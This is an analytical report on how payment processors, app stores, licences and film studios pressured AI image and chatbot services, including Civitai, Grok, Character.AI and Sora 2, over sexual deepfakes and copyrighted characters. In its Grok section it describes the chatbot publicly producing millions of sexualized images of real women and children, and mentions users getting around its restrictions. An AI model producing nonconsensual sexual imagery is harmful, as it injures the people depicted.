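Civitai told users in May that it expected to accept cards again within a month. In the meantime it planned to take cryptocurrency and direct bank transfers, and it later tried gift cards too. None of these came close to replacing cards. By its own count, 29,500 people bought Buzz in April and 13,800 in September, a 53 percent fall. Some buyers may have left because of the new content rules rather than the trouble of paying, and Civitai's figures don't separate the two. Still, this is a rare published estimate of how losing card payments affects an AI service, and Civitai was still operating at the end of the period.

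On October 13 Civitai turned Civitai Green, a filtered version of its site, into a separate business with its own currency. Users could buy that currency by card through Stripe, but could not make or view sexual material on Civitai Green. The main site kept its sexual content and did not take card payments.

Civitai also restricted Blue Buzz, a free currency that users earned by taking part in the community and had been able to spend on any images they liked. Civitai now limited it to non-sexual images on both sites, partly because, it said, the card processor required this. Users who had never paid by card could no longer spend the Blue Buzz they had saved for adult images. Civitai conceded that these users had lost the most and told them the alternative was "no Civitai at all".

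Civitai also promised that civitai.com would remain its "freedom-first platform" and that this "won't change". Six months later, in April 2026, it removed sexual content from civitai.com and moved the mature material to a new address, civitai.red. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* attributes the move largely to mainstream payment processors. Civitai's October account makes that plausible, but a list of rival websites is weak evidence of a cause. According to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's sales page, the mature site has accepted only cryptocurrency since the split.

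The arrangement was still in place in November 2026. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) collects the company's weekly updates, which describe a single library shown on two sites. A creator can give a model a different title, description and cover on each site, and Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content as the creator types. In January 2025 the processors had demanded that Civitai remove sexual material entirely. Civitai has removed it only from the site that takes cards, which may be the only site the processors cared about.

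Users have gained some recourse. Since August 2026 Civitai has told them which rule a removed item broke, and in October it opened an appeal form on the site. These changes help creators challenge a moderator's mistake, such as classing a landscape as pornography, but not the rule itself, because Civitai can't grant an appeal against its processor's conditions.

Card companies do not treat all AI pornography alike. Sogni advertises more than 50 uncensored models to adults and says customers can pay for any of them by card. If so, the difference may be that Sogni chooses which models to run, while Civitai accepts uploads from anyone. Civitai gave much the same explanation in October, when it said that open model sharing itself made processors nervous. A processor can review 50 models but cannot keep up with daily uploads from the public.

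### Tensor.Art and Stability AI

Some of Civitai's users moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site. In July 2025 Tensor.Art said it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models, tools and posts, along with those depicting real celebrities. It blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. It is unclear which processors were involved or how long the restrictions lasted. Because the two sites introduced such similar restrictions so close together, processors were probably applying a common standard, though none has published one for AI models.

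The same month, Stability AI, the company that created Stable Diffusion, changed its acceptable use policy to prohibit people from making sexually explicit material with its models, effective July 31. Civitai had to comply because it hosted and ran those models under Stability AI's license. This restriction came through a license rather than through card payments. A model's developer can attach conditions to its use, and a site that breaks them risks losing the right to use the model and facing a copyright claim.

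Civitai said in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would withdraw the affected models from its generator and delete sexual images people had made with them. The deletion covered fewer than 6,000 images. The generator also stopped running 563 add-ons and other derivatives, but people could still download them. Uploaders had seven days to save their images.

The change did little because it didn't cover the models people used for pornography. It applied to newer releases such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 but not to the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, probably because Stability AI had released those under earlier licenses. Modified versions of SDXL are very popular. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) traced 22,135 models offering content that hosting sites restrict, mostly sexual, and found that more than half were built on two SDXL offshoots, Illustrious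 and Pony.

There is no documented evidence that pressure from payment firms led to Stability AI's decision. Civitai, Tensor.Art and Steam all changed their rules under such pressure that spring and summer, but the timing alone is weak evidence that Stability AI did the same. Civitai had been quick to blame processors for everything else, yet it did not blame them for this. Stability AI also sells to businesses and had its own reasons to avoid a connection with deepfake pornography.

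Model developers' licenses still bind Civitai, even where card companies no longer do. Since October 2026, it has marked some models on civitai.red "SFW only" because their licenses forbid mature content. Accepting cryptocurrency instead of cards can keep a site running, but it doesn't remove these license conditions.

### Where the banned models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the May ban, according to Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had been collecting data from the site. Using their list, a reporter found that users had put more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (July 2025).

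Volunteers had begun saving models earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that payment firms were forcing changes. They worked faster after the ban, helped by a short period in which Civitai let uploaders retrieve their files. Giving notice of a removal is fair to a site's honest users, but it also gives everyone else time to make copies.

About one in ten of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on one site within two months. The true share was probably higher, since people could have posted copies elsewhere, and the figure excludes the millions of downloads already on home computers. But a file in an archive is much less convenient than one on Civitai, where a newcomer could run it in the site's generator or pay a stranger to make another. 404 Media had good reason to be cynical about Civitai, yet it expected the ban to significantly hamper the production of nonconsensual pornography,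 "at least temporarily". That seems right, though nobody has measured how many fewer abusive images people made.

Hugging Face was slow to act. Its policy prohibited sexual content made without consent but did not expressly forbid models of real people. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that some of the models were still available more than a week after 404 Media's story, including one for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. After Transformer sent it links, Hugging Face removed only some of the models and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. There is no public sign that payment firms pressed Hugging Face as they had pressed Civitai.

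Wang and colleagues used later data, up to May 2026. They searched eight model-sharing sites for models that advertised something at least one site's policy prohibited or restricted, and found 23,947. They call these models harmful, but the category is broad. Three-quarters involved nudity or sex, much of it legal, more than a third imitated characters or other intellectual property, and only 935 depicted real people.

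The drop from 35,000 deepfake models to 935 is not a reliable measure of the ban's effect, because the two teams counted different things. Hawkins and colleagues collected everything under a label that Civitai's users applied, while Wang and colleagues searched for models whose creators openly advertised prohibited uses. After the ban, anyone who wanted to keep such a model online had a reason to stop advertising it. The abuse had not ended, since at least 16 of the 935 models imitated particular online content creators and had been trained on those people's social media posts.

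Wang and colleagues found that an archive site added a huge batch of models copied from Civitai on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai announced its new rules. This looks more like a backup than the migration they describe, because creators kept adding models of these kinds to Civitai at almost the same rate, with 451 in April and 446 in May.

The study also estimates that 11.99 percent of models were banned by their original host but stayed available, though its abstract and introduction disagree on what this is a percentage of. The abstract uses the whole sample, which would mean about 2,900 models, and the introduction uses the archive's holdings, which would mean about 1,000. Either way, the figure includes bans by other sites and for other reasons, so it doesn't measure what proportion of Civitai's deleted deepfakes survived.

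The likeness ban was, on balance, probably good for the women in those models. It made a large collection of abusive tools harder to reach at a time when, as Transformer noted, neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing such tools. The ban has also lasted. In 2026, Wang and colleagues found that all seven sites with a published policy, including Civitai, prohibited or restricted models of real people.

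But the ban also removed a good deal of lawful work. Two of the deleted models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to mock. Artists who had made models of their own faces lost them too. A consent rule would have spared these models and still removed nearly everything that made the site notorious. The April rules are harder to defend, because they prohibited drawings of hypnosis a month before Civitai acted decisively to protect real victims.

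### The attorneys general's letter

In August 2025, 47 state attorneys general urged major payment companies to use this power and stop serving sellers of tools and content for nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. They sent a similar appeal to search engines. The attorneys general did not order the payment companies to do anything, but they enforce consumer protection law in their states and can sue companies that break it, so a payment firm would not have read their letter as mere advice.

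The letter came three months after Civitai's likeness ban, so it can't have caused the ban. It may have discouraged processors from taking Civitai back on easier terms, and it could have contributed to the April 2026 split, although Civitai has not said so. This is a fairly mild case of jawboning, because the officials made their request in public and aimed it at nonconsensual sexual images, which many states had already outlawed.

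The attorneys general sent payment firms a letter asking them to drop sellers of deepfake tools, and seven months later the FTC sent letters warning them against dropping law-abiding customers. A processor could comply with both requests by refusing payments for the abusive models while serving everyone else on the site, but it would first have to identify those models.

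## Apple's App Store and Grok's sexual deepfakes

App stores can cut off an AI product as abruptly as card companies can. In January 2026 Apple privately threatened to remove Grok, xAI's chatbot, from the iPhone's App Store because people were using it to undress women in photos. The public found out in April, when NBC News obtained a letter in which Apple described the threat to three US senators.

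### What people made with Grok

Grok has a public account on X (formerly Twitter), the social network that xAI owns. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter real photos of women and children, often by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the nine days from then, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

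The best-known estimate is three million sexualized images in 11 days. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and campaign group, which took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made between December 29 and January 8. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* sets out. It then scaled up the sample:

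S = N × k/n

where S is the estimated number of sexualized images, N the total number of images (about 4.6 million), k the number of sexualized images in the sample and n the sample size. This gives about 3 million. The same calculation turns the 101 sexualized images of children in the sample into an estimate of more than 23,000.

With a sample this large, sampling error could shift the main estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is based on far fewer images and could be off by a fifth. CCDH's definition of a sexualized image matters more than either error. It included anyone in underwear or swimwear, as well as people in sexual positions. According to Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the three million images may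 therefore show people who asked for the picture, or who don't exist.

Conger and her colleagues at the *New York Times* made a more cautious estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. They ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked some of the results by hand. The two estimates are compatible because CCDH also counted men and children and covered two more days. Neither estimate includes images people made privately in Grok's own app.

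### What Apple demanded

Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján wrote to Apple and Google in January, asking them to remove X and Grok from their stores until Musk dealt with the problem. Apple replied on January 30. Going by the extracts in 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*, events ran in this order:

1. After receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, Apple found both apps in breach of its guidelines and told the developers to produce a plan for better content moderation.
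2. The developers submitted an update to Grok. Apple rejected it because the "changes didn't go far enough".
3. They submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations", but it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.
4. After more changes, Apple concluded that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

Apple was writing to senators who wanted both apps removed, so it had good reason to sound tough. It also had good reason not to lie to them, and X did not contradict Apple's account when it became public. In a statement that week, X listed its safeguards but did not mention Apple.

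Leeman reports in *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk's Grok From App Store* that X and xAI were already suing Apple for allegedly dragging out its reviews of Grok, which Apple denies. Removing Grok would have given the two companies a new complaint, and this may have made Apple more patient.

### Which changes came from Apple

X announced its restrictions in January without mentioning Apple. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* calls Apple "the instigator of the changes", and The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* also attributes them to the letter. Both claims go further than the evidence. Press accounts of the letter give no dates for Apple's rejections or its approval, so only the last change in this table has a documented link to Apple.

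| Date (2026) | Change | Link to Apple |
|---|---|---|
| January 8 or 9 | X limits Grok's image tools there to paying users | None documented |
| January 14 | X stops the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothes | Plausible, since Apple found X largely repaired |
| January 14 | X blocks images of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever they are illegal | Weak |
| By January 30 | The developers change the Grok app enough for Apple to approve it | Stated by Apple |

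Conger and colleagues found that the first restriction, a paywall, significantly reduced the number of images. xAI introduced it while several governments were already investigating, and said it was meant to keep anonymous users from abusing the tool. Apple may have been pressing the company by then, but a paywall would be an unusual response to a complaint about indecent content.

The geographic block was evidently a response to national laws, because X's statement, quoted by DW, limited it to "those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Apple's guidelines, by contrast, prohibit pornographic apps whether or not the pictures are legal.

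Apple's influence is easiest to see in the Grok app. The January 14 restrictions covered Grok on X but not its separate app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private on January 22. That fits Apple's complaint that the Grok app lagged behind X. By the spring, Grok's iPhone and Android apps were refusing to undress women in uploaded photos in tests by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group. Apple had demanded changes to the app that X's public promises did not cover, so it probably helped cause at least some of those changes. But regulators were also pressing Grok's developer. And if Apple approved the update before January 22, it approved an app that could still produce the kind of images it had complained about.

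### How App Review works

Apple's App Review team checks each new app and update before people can download it. Most iPhone owners can get apps only from Apple's store, so developers need Apple's approval to reach them with an app.

Apple probably judged Grok under section 1.1 of its public guidelines, which bans content that is "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" or "just plain creepy". Clause 1.1.4 bars "overtly sexual or pornographic material", and 1.1.1 covers content that could humiliate or harm a particular person, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. Developers can read these rules in advance, but the word "creepy" gives Apple about as much discretion as the goodwill clause gives Mastercard.

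Apple's employees decide whether an app complies. A developer who disagrees can appeal to the App Review Board, which is also part of Apple. A woman whose picture someone has altered can report the app, but she can't appeal Apple's decision to approve it.

Apple publishes yearly totals of the apps it rejects and removes, but not its correspondence with developers. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who was considering a new law, had to ask the company for basic facts in his *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026), sent on April 1: how many people Apple employs to find undressing apps, how many reports it had received in the past year, and how many such apps it had found itself.

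Apple's app review suits ordinary software better than AI. Reviewers see what an app does when they test it, but image generators usually run on the developer's servers, and the developer can change them later without submitting anything to Apple. Rejecting an update also leaves the old version on people's phones. Apple's refusal to approve Grok's update therefore did little by itself to protect anyone, and the threat to remove the app probably mattered more.

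### What Google did

Google's rule was more specific than Apple's, banning apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even when the developer labels them as pranks. X and Grok nevertheless stayed in the Google Play Store throughout. Google had not published a reply to the senators by April, and no letter like Apple's has become public. Google may have pressed xAI privately or waited for Apple and the regulators to act.

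### The smaller undressing apps

Grok was one of many apps that could digitally undress people. In January, the Tech Transparency Project searched the Apple and Google app stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested the apps it found on AI-made pictures of women, to avoid abusing anyone real. The group's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* describes one app, rated suitable for nine-year-olds in the App Store, that turned a picture of a woman in a sweater and jeans into a video of her dancing topless.

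In April, the Tech Transparency Project repeated the exercise in *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*. It tested the first ten results for each of seven search terms, and about 40 percent of the apps could show women undressed or in scanty clothing. Both stores also ran ads for such apps. The group's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), published in October, used test accounts for a 13-year-old boy.

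| Report | Apps found | Downloads | Lifetime revenue | Removed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 47 on Apple, 55 on Google | 705 million | $117 million | Apple 28, Google 31 |
| April | 18 on Apple, 20 on Google | 483 million | $122 million | Apple 15, Google 7 |
| October | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | Some by each store |

The January figures cover 64 different apps, 38 of which were in both stores. Apple said it had removed 28 apps, but the group counted 27.

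The revenue figures cover everything the apps earned, including from people who only wanted to put a friend's face on a movie star. Revenue from undressing apps can't have risen 32-fold between April and October, so the October search probably picked up some very popular general-purpose apps. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) points out that the October tally also included apps that could only add bikinis or lingerie.

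*Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) wrongly describes the $3.9 billion as Apple and Google's revenue. The stores take up to 30 percent of in-app purchases, so their share would be at most about $1.2 billion. Even that amount would be embarrassing, because the stores claim to ban many of these apps.

Apple tended to remove deepfake apps after other people had found them. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent cease-and-desist letters naming eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google* (2026). Apple then removed several, according to Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026). In August it removed another that Meta had been advertising. In November it removed 19 apps after a Wired investigation found a network of apps that hid deepfake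 tools behind ordinary features, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

In October, Apple rewrote its guidelines to expressly ban apps that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and added guideline 2.5.19, which forbids hiding harmful features during review, according to CaraComp's *Deepfake Protection* (2026). Sherman, a campaign director at the women's advocacy group UltraViolet, objects that Apple's rules already prohibited such apps. The explicit wording makes the rule easier for developers to follow, but the older wording was clear enough for Apple to remove dozens of apps after it received a list of them.

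The problem is much wider than apps that advertise undressing. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and found that 109 could make nonconsensual nudes, according to Indicator.

### Whether Grok's safeguards held

After the January limits, nine Reuters reporters ran dozens of prompts and found that Grok still made sexualized images of people without their consent, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that a Verge journalist found Grok would still undress him in images, for free, in the app, on the website and on X. Apple had approved the app by January 30, so its standard for "substantially improved" was evidently fairly low.

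The problem had eased by April. NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* found dozens of sexualized images of real women posted on X over the previous month, compared with millions in January. None of the women were naked, and none appeared to be minors. Grok turned down or ignored many requests, though some users had found ways around its restrictions.

These results come from public posts, and nobody outside the company can count what people make privately. The fall may also be partly due to the novelty wearing off, which iDrop News thinks was the main cause. But it offers no data, and the sharp drop after the paywall suggests that the restrictions caused at least part of the fall. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Wired found sexualized deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's website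 in June, and that they disappeared after Wired asked about them.

One of the Tech Transparency Project's April tests showed a limit to Apple's leverage. Grok's own apps refused to undress a woman, but an iPhone app called Uncensored AI, which used xAI's technology, did it. Its developer in Tokyo said he had "no idea" Grok could produce such extreme content, and tightened his app's settings. xAI had apparently added safeguards to its own apps without making the underlying image generator refuse such requests in every app that used it. Apple reviews apps one at a time, so it could approve Grok while another app in the same store sold access to much the same capability with fewer limits.

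### Whether Apple should have removed Grok

Donohoe's *Apple App Store threatened to remove Grok over deepfakes* reports that a coalition of 28 advocacy groups joined the three senators in calling for the removal of X and Grok. The senators mainly argued for consistency, saying in Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* that ignoring X's conduct would "make a mockery of your moderation practices". Apple defends its control of iPhone apps, in public and in court, by claiming that its store is safer than downloading apps directly. The senators thought leaving Grok up undermined that defense.

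They also pointed out how quickly the stores had removed apps that let people report sightings of immigration agents, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. One was ICEBlock, which Apple removed under guideline 1.1.1 without a court order. Apple had a reason to remove it, since such an app could put officers at risk. But Grok was already harming a great many people, and Apple gave its developer several chances to fix the app.

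The case for Apple's approach is that a private threat got results without taking a popular app away from people who used it lawfully. Removal would also have had a limited effect, because Grok would have remained available on the web and on phones that already had it. In October tests by the Tech Transparency Project, undressing apps kept working on its phones even after the stores had removed them. A developer has a reason to cooperate while it can still keep its place in the store, and Apple has less leverage once it removes the app.

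According to a Verge report copied by techyes, when Apple removed the 28 apps in January, it also warned some smaller developers to fix their apps' violations or face removal, and it later restored two of the 28. The difference in treatment was therefore smaller than critics suggest, although no small developer was making millions of these images in public.

Still, the arguments against removing Grok apply equally to the apps Apple did remove. Many of those also had harmless uses, and copies already installed kept working. The obvious differences are Grok's size, the lawsuit and Musk's ability to make trouble. The senators had asked only for a suspension until the problem was fixed, and Apple had done much the same to Tumblr in 2018. A suspension in early January would probably have brought a faster and more thorough fix, and would have been fairer to the small developers.

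Apple could also have kept Grok in the store and announced its demands. Women who appeared in the images would have known whom to complain to and what Apple had required, and outsiders could have tested the approved version against that standard. Instead they learned of the demands only when a letter leaked in April, and nobody outside the companies yet knows exactly what Apple asked for.

On November 18, 2026, the same three senators questioned technology companies again, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). UltraViolet has asked the state attorneys general to take legal action against the app stores. In early December, Grok was still available in both stores.

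## Film studios' legal letters: Character.AI, Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0

Film studios own characters that millions of users want to play with, and they can sue AI developers, though they can't stop a developer's card payments or remove its app from phones. From September 2025, complaints from Hollywood helped change what three products would generate: the chatbot service Character.AI, OpenAI's Sora 2, and Seedance 2.0, a video model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. All three companies announced changes within about a week, long before any court could have ruled on whether they had broken the law.

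### How a letter works on a developer

In September 2025 Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter, which Axios' *Scoop* quotes. Disney alleged violations of copyright and of the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, and told the company to stop immediately and confirm this in writing. Without that confirmation, Disney said, it would "take all necessary means" to protect its property and reputation.

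Under American copyright law, the owner of a registered work can ask for statutory damages instead of proving a loss. A court can award up to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Ignoring a studio's letter makes the higher limit more likely to apply, because the developer will struggle to claim it didn't know it was infringing.

If a developer refuses to comply and the studio sues, the developer can expect to pay

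C = L + p × n × d

where L is the cost of defending the suit, p the chance of losing, n the number of works and d the damages for each. Suppose a chatbot company earns $1 million a year from a studio's characters. A defense would cost $5 million, the studio lists 100 works at $150,000 each, and the company puts its chance of losing at one in five. Expected damages are $3 million, so refusing would cost about $8 million. Even if the company were certain to win, it would need five years of revenue from those characters just to pay its lawyers. A judge can make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees, but the winner can't count on it. And if the company did win, its competitors could rely on the ruling without having paid for it.

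The letter also suits the studio because it costs very little and doesn't risk a ruling that the developer's use was legal. It reaches the company's top lawyer the same day, while suing abroad can be very slow. Studios learned that serving court papers in Singapore and China could take eight to 24 months, according to a Deadline report quoted on Currier's copyright blog.

### What the law leaves open

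A developer's chance of losing a copyright suit is hard to estimate, because courts haven't settled how copyright applies to generative AI. Copying films to train a model may infringe copyright, and the model's output may infringe it too. Developers usually defend both by claiming fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission.

Courts have reached different results on AI training. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that AI companies had made fair use of books, though one judge said such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on the case summaries of its rival Westlaw. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so the ruling doesn't decide whether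 a company may train a video model on films. The *New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI over the use of its articles was still pending in November 2026. Barkin, in *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate*, expected that case to determine whether OpenAI could train Sora without permission.

The studios have a stronger case over output. To decide whether a use is fair, courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the new use, the nature of the original, how much the new work takes, and the effect on the original's market. Barkin thinks most of these are a problem for Sora, because the originals are creative works and the clips also serve to entertain. In 2023 the Supreme Court held, in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, that the first factor will probably weigh against fair use when a commercial use has much the same purpose as the original and no other justification.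 A video that simply continues a SpongeBob episode therefore has a weak fair use defense, but a parody of the show has a respectable one.

It is also unclear what counts as a character. Duan complains that copyright law has no proper test for this, and that courts have extended the special protection for characters to cars in films. Batman is protected, but a studio that lists everything recognizable from a Batman film may be claiming more than it owns.

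Infringement is even harder to judge for chatbots, because they may imitate a character's name and manner without copying any particular scene. In *Infringement Through Imitation*, Herrera (2026) says it is unclear whether the law required Character.AI to remove Disney's characters. She concludes that such chatbots most likely infringe, and that the platform should be liable because it generates, distributes and controls the characters. Character.AI would presumably respond that its users create the characters, and that federal law protects websites from damages over users' uploads if they remove material when its owner complains. That protection may not apply, because Character.AI's own model writes the conversations.

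Disney had also shown that it was willing to sue. In June 2025, it and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney over near-exact pictures of characters such as Homer Simpson and Elsa, as TheWrap's *Disney Hits Character.AI With Cease-and-Desist Over Unauthorized Character Use* reports. In September, Warner Bros. Discovery sued Midjourney too, and all three companies sued the Chinese developer MiniMax. Character.AI received its letter later that month.

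### Character.AI

On Character.AI, people can describe a character for the company's model to play in conversation. Many users came for characters they already knew from films, books and games.

In late 2024, Character.AI had already deleted a large number of chatbots based on *Harry Potter*, *Game of Thrones*, DC comics and *Looney Tunes*, all linked to Warner Bros. Discovery. It cited copyright law but wouldn't say whether Warner had asked for the deletions. Dupré found in *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They’re Not Coming Back* that the deletions were patchy. Most chatbots called "Severus Snape" were gone, but "Husband Snape" and "Dad Snape" survived, and some users got around the restrictions by calling Harry Potter "the boy who lived". Character.AI said it used blocklists, and a list of names would be expected to leave such gaps.

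Disney's letter was partly about child safety. Two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, had reported that Character.AI's chatbots engaged in "grooming and sexual exploitation" with accounts registered to children. Disney cited the report and said the infringing chatbots were sometimes sexually exploitative. Raising this concern also helped Disney's trademark claim, which depends on confused customers and damage to the brand. In a passage quoted by WDWNT (2025), Disney said the chatbots misled people, "including vulnerable young people", into thinking they were dealing with its characters.

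Character.AI said it had removed the characters by the time Axios published the letter, about a week after Disney sent it. The evidence that it removed them all is mainly the company's word, and Herrera writes that it "allegedly" did so. Some Disney characters may well have remained, since the Warner deletions were patchy.

Removing the characters did little for children's safety, because a user could recreate the same personality under an invented name and the chatbot would be just as dangerous to a 13-year-old. The more relevant change came on October 29, 2025, when Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Fortune (2025) links that decision to several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children. Disney's complaint may have added to the pressure, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

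Character.AI said it was "always up to rightsholders to decide how people may interact with their IP". That concedes more than copyright law requires, because fair use lets people use some material without the owner's approval. A fan who had written a satirical Darth Vader might have had a decent defense in court, but the company had no reason to pay to argue it. It offered rightsholders tools to build "revenue-generating experiences" with their characters, but in its statement it offered nothing to the people who had written the deleted characters.

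### Sora 2

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, living people had to opt in before anyone could use their likeness, but studios had to opt out to keep their characters from being used. OpenAI had told some studios this before the launch. It refused blanket opt-outs, according to *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* (Jackson, 2025), so a studio couldn't exclude all its characters with one request. Disney opted out, and users reported that they couldn't generate Spider-Man or Darth Vader. SpongeBob, Pikachu and Mario were available.

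By October 4 Altman had announced that rightsholders would get "more granular control" through a system similar to the opt-in for likenesses. They could decide how people used their characters, "including not at all". Altman also promised to try sharing revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear. He warned that some videos would still get past the restrictions, and said only that the change would come "soon".

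It is unclear who forced this reversal. Cartoon Brew reported that agencies and studios had been telling clients to opt out and that lawyers were predicting suits. The best-known demand, a statement from the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade group for the major studios, came on October 6, too late to have caused the reversal. Two big talent agencies, Creative Artists Agency (CAA) and United Talent Agency (UTA), attacked the app later that week. If a studio sent OpenAI a formal letter before Altman's post, it has not become public.

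Fear of lawsuits seems enough to explain why OpenAI dropped its launch policy, especially with Disney already in court against Midjourney. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) argues instead that nobody forced OpenAI, and that the company launched with a provocative policy to get press coverage and then dropped it. This argument has some merit, since OpenAI could evidently block Disney's characters from the start and so could have blocked other studios' too. OpenAI also gained from waiting, because videos of famous characters helped push the app to the top of the App Store. But it would have had the same incentives if it had merely hoped that studios would tolerate the policy, and outsiders could hardly tell a planned retreat from a forced one.

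The Motion Picture Association (MPA) wanted more than Altman had offered. An opt-in rule requires OpenAI to get permission before allowing a character in videos, but the MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, also wanted OpenAI to answer for every infringing video that got through anyway. He said in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that preventing infringement "remains their responsibility – not rightsholders'".

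### Bryan Cranston and Martin Luther King Jr.

The actor Bryan Cranston complained about enforcement, since users could generate him even though he had never opted in. His complaint was precise and easy to check, because anyone could type his name into the app and see what came out. He told his union, SAG-AFTRA, and on October 20 he, the union, OpenAI and the talent agencies issued a joint statement. According to Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), OpenAI expressed regret for what it called "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its guardrails. The written policy stayed the same.

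Some people liked the opt-in rule. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul let people use his likeness and got more than a billion views in six days, though he also said he was an investor in OpenAI (Rosenberg, *Forgiveness Before Permission*).

The dead had no such protection, and OpenAI let users make videos of people such as Robin Williams and Fred Rogers until their families objected. When it blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. on October 16, OpenAI acknowledged a free speech interest in depicting historical figures but said other estates could also ask it to block videos. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, noted that it was unclear who counted as a public or historical figure and whether each estate would have to apply separately.

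King's daughter Bernice pointed out that many states let estates control a dead person's likeness, some for as long as 100 years. Other states give estates no such right, so OpenAI's policy gave every estate a veto that only some would have had in court. The veto could cover satire and documentary use as well as insults. Families also had to find the videos before they could object to them. Robin Williams's daughter, Zelda, begged people to stop sending her AI videos of him, which she called "horrible slop", according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*.

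By then OpenAI had said it would block well-known characters on Sora's public feed and take down videos that broke the new policy. Glenn Pudelka, a copyright lawyer, said in mid-October that "early returns" suggested rightsholders were declining to opt in, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Sora 2 Copyright Calculations Highlight New Role for Agencies as Risk Whisperers*.

### Disney's license and the end of Sora

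Disney changed its mind in December 2025, when it announced a three-year license that would let Sora users make videos with characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. It also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The day before the announcement, it had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter accusing the company of using AI models to copy Disney's characters on a massive scale. Disney was evidently willing to let an AI company use its characters on agreed terms, and a license is worth more if competitors can't use the same characters for free.

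Even with a license, it isn't clear that anyone owns the new parts of a user's AI-generated video of Elsa, because US copyright requires a human author. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) advises owners who experiment with AI to treat AI-generated pictures of their characters as preliminary material and have people substantially rework them. The firm thinks a clear answer on ownership may be years away.

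OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and the Disney deal ended with it, before any money had changed hands. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that Sora used vast computing resources relative to its revenue, and that the license fell through after OpenAI announced the closure. A later article on the same site, *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026), gives the end of the deal as one reason for the closure. The first account is more convincing, because Sora's running costs gave OpenAI a reason to close the app whatever Disney did, and a license for Sora's users was of little use once the app was closing.

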